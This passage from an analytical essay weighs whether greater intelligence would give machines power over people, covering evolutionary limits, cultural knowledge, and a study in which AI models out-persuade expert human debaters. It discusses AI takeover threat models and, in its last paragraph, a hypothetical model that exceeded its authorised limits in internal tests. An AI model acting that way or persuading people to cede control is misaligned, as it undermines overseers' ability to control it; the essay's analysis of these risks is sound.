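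The larger study deserves more weight because it measured what happened to people instead of what colleagues thought of them. Both results could be correct, since a manager can be unpopular and still earn a good living. Neither study provides much evidence about extreme ability. A representative sample of 48,558 people would include only about 65 with an IQ above 145.

Extending these results to a machine would be risky even if they were clear. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone with a score of 130 is not 30 per cent more intelligent than average, and no scale covers intelligence outside the human range. Something new may also happen outside that range, just as water that only gets hotter between 20 and 90 °C boils at about 100 °C.

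Careers also measure only the benefits of intelligence that a person keeps. Grace observes that someone twice as clever as everyone else does not get technology that is twice as good, but can only buy more of what society already has. The inventors of antibiotics and the transistor greatly increased human power, but most of that power went to others. So the income of clever people is a poor guide to what a whole population of cleverer people, or machines, could do.

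### How much room is left

Even a vastly more intelligent player cannot beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, because the human can always force a draw. Grace calls the room for improvement above human performance "headroom" and expects it to vary a great deal between tasks. Forks are already about as good as they can be. Mathematics probably has much more headroom, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once.

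The best chess programs beat every human, but they draw nearly every game against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers have to give them openings that favour one side. An ability can therefore be decisive against people but give almost no advantage against an equally able rival. Grace imagines that if brilliant machine prosecutors faced brilliant machine defence lawyers, trials would end much as they do now.

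Some problems get harder faster than ability grows. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors multiply. If they doubled every two days, a forecaster who made the starting error a thousand times smaller would see only about 20 days further ahead. Physical work also limits how much time faster thinking can save. If thinking takes a fifth of the ten years needed to develop a drug, a machine that thought instantly would finish in eight. If thinking takes nine-tenths of the time, as it might in mathematics, the same machine would finish the work ten times as fast.

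These limits make it unlikely that greater intelligence would increase every kind of power, but a machine would not need every kind. People control what happens to gorillas even though they can't predict the weather much more than a month ahead.

### Which of evolution's limits apply to machines

A brain that uses 300 kilocalories a day runs on about 15 watts. This was a serious burden for a forager, but a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as nearly seven million such brains. Energy limits machines too, because electricity and chips are expensive and current systems use far more power than a brain does. However, while a hungry child could not get more food at will, a company can buy more electricity and chips whenever it expects the results to be worth the price.

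Birth does not limit the size of a computer, whereas a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Slow growth limits machines less than it limits people. Training a leading model takes months and a lot of money, but the developer can then run as many copies as its computers allow, while every child has to start learning from nothing. Long wires slow machines down too, but much less than they slow brains. A nerve signal moving at 10 metres a second takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain. In that time, a signal in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres.

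Rivals can still copy a company's methods and take some of its profit. But companies fund inventiveness in machines when they expect to earn money from it, so it doesn't depend on how many children the inventor has. Companies can also charge customers or keep their methods secret, which the woman with the net could not do. Distrust of the clever may limit machines more than it limited people. Grace expects employers to avoid a capable system if they can't tell what its goals are, and to prefer a less capable one that they understand.

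Mutation is the easiest limit to escape, since computers can copy a model without error. But something similar can happen between generations of models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rarer patterns in the original data. Developers, unlike animals, can prevent this by keeping the original data.

Engineers can also reach designs that evolution cannot easily reach. Yudkowsky gives the example of the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times because half a wheel is no use to an animal. An engineer can imagine the whole wheel before making any of it. He infers that improving a mind should be no harder for engineers than for natural selection, although selection has a head start of many millions of years. The engineers' advantage is plausible for a wheel, which they understand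 completely, but less certain for a neural network, whose abilities come from training that its developers only partly understand.

Most of the obstacles that may have kept people from becoming cleverer are therefore weak or absent for machines, so the argument from missing selection gives us very little evidence about machines. But even without those obstacles, extra intelligence might not bring power.

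### Starting with everyone else's knowledge

If the cultural account is right, a clever newcomer is as weak as Franklin's crew until it has learned what others know. A language model begins with an enormous amount of what people have written down, so it is never quite in the crew's position. But some knowledge is missing from that text. Netsilik mothers, for example, did not learn to sew boots from books. Grace points out that people also learn by living among others, and that a factory owner profits from knowledge that no one there could explain but that is built into the machinery.

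Copying may also change how knowledge grows. In Henrich's model, skill falls because most copies are worse than the original, and rises because a few are better. With exact copying, a population of identical machines would never lose a technique the way the Polar Inuit lost the kayak, but it would also never find a better one through copying errors. It would have to improve by experimenting deliberately. A million copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, which could make them less inventive than a million different people.

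However, a million people think far less effectively than their number suggests. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of many thousands, who voted on each move, in a game played over the internet. Yudkowsky argues that human civilisation wastes most of its brainpower. Few people are scientists, each scientist spends years learning what others already know, and organisations lose some of what they produce. By his argument, a machine would need to match only the thinking left after these losses. The chess game overstates this waste, because voting is a bad way to combine ideas. The physicists who built the atomic bomb divided the work, and no single person could have replaced them. But copies of a machine could also divide work, and could pass on what they had learned without years of teaching.

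Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the idea that AI must repeat the human leap. He argues that people made it because they had always learned a great deal during their lives, and nearly all of it was lost when they died. Once they could pass more of it on, they made an enormous one-time gain. Developers already train AI on accumulated human knowledge, so AI has no comparable store of lost learning to recover. This is a good objection to using human history as a forecast, but it would be weaker if AI systems learned a lot from their work and then forgot it, since sharing those lessons between copies could bring a smaller leap of the same kind.

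A machine with access to knowledge may not control what that knowledge produces. Grace expects machines a little more capable than people to sell their work in the ordinary economy, with the income going to the companies that own them, so the owners would gain power before the machines do. People will also have AI tools, so a machine acting independently would have to outdo people who use them, and its lead over those people could be much smaller than its lead over an unaided person.

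### Out-arguing the champions

Persuasion is a direct test, because a machine that can change people's minds doesn't need a body to have power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included top performers in a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win up to £1,000.

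| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give their own money to Save the Children.

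The AI's lead came from writing faster and at greater length, not from finding better arguments than the best humans could. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and as slowly as a debater, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Speed is still a form of power, and this result supports the idea that machines may overtake people through speed and numbers before they are much more intelligent.

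The experiments measured small changes of opinion, right after a conversation that people had agreed to have. Persuading a stranger to move 13 points on a scale is much easier than persuading a company to give up control of its computers. Suppose a company shelved a new model after internal tests in which it sometimes exceeded its authorised limits. The company would still decide whether to release the model, however persuasive the model was, but it would be using that power because the model was already doing things that nobody had authorised.
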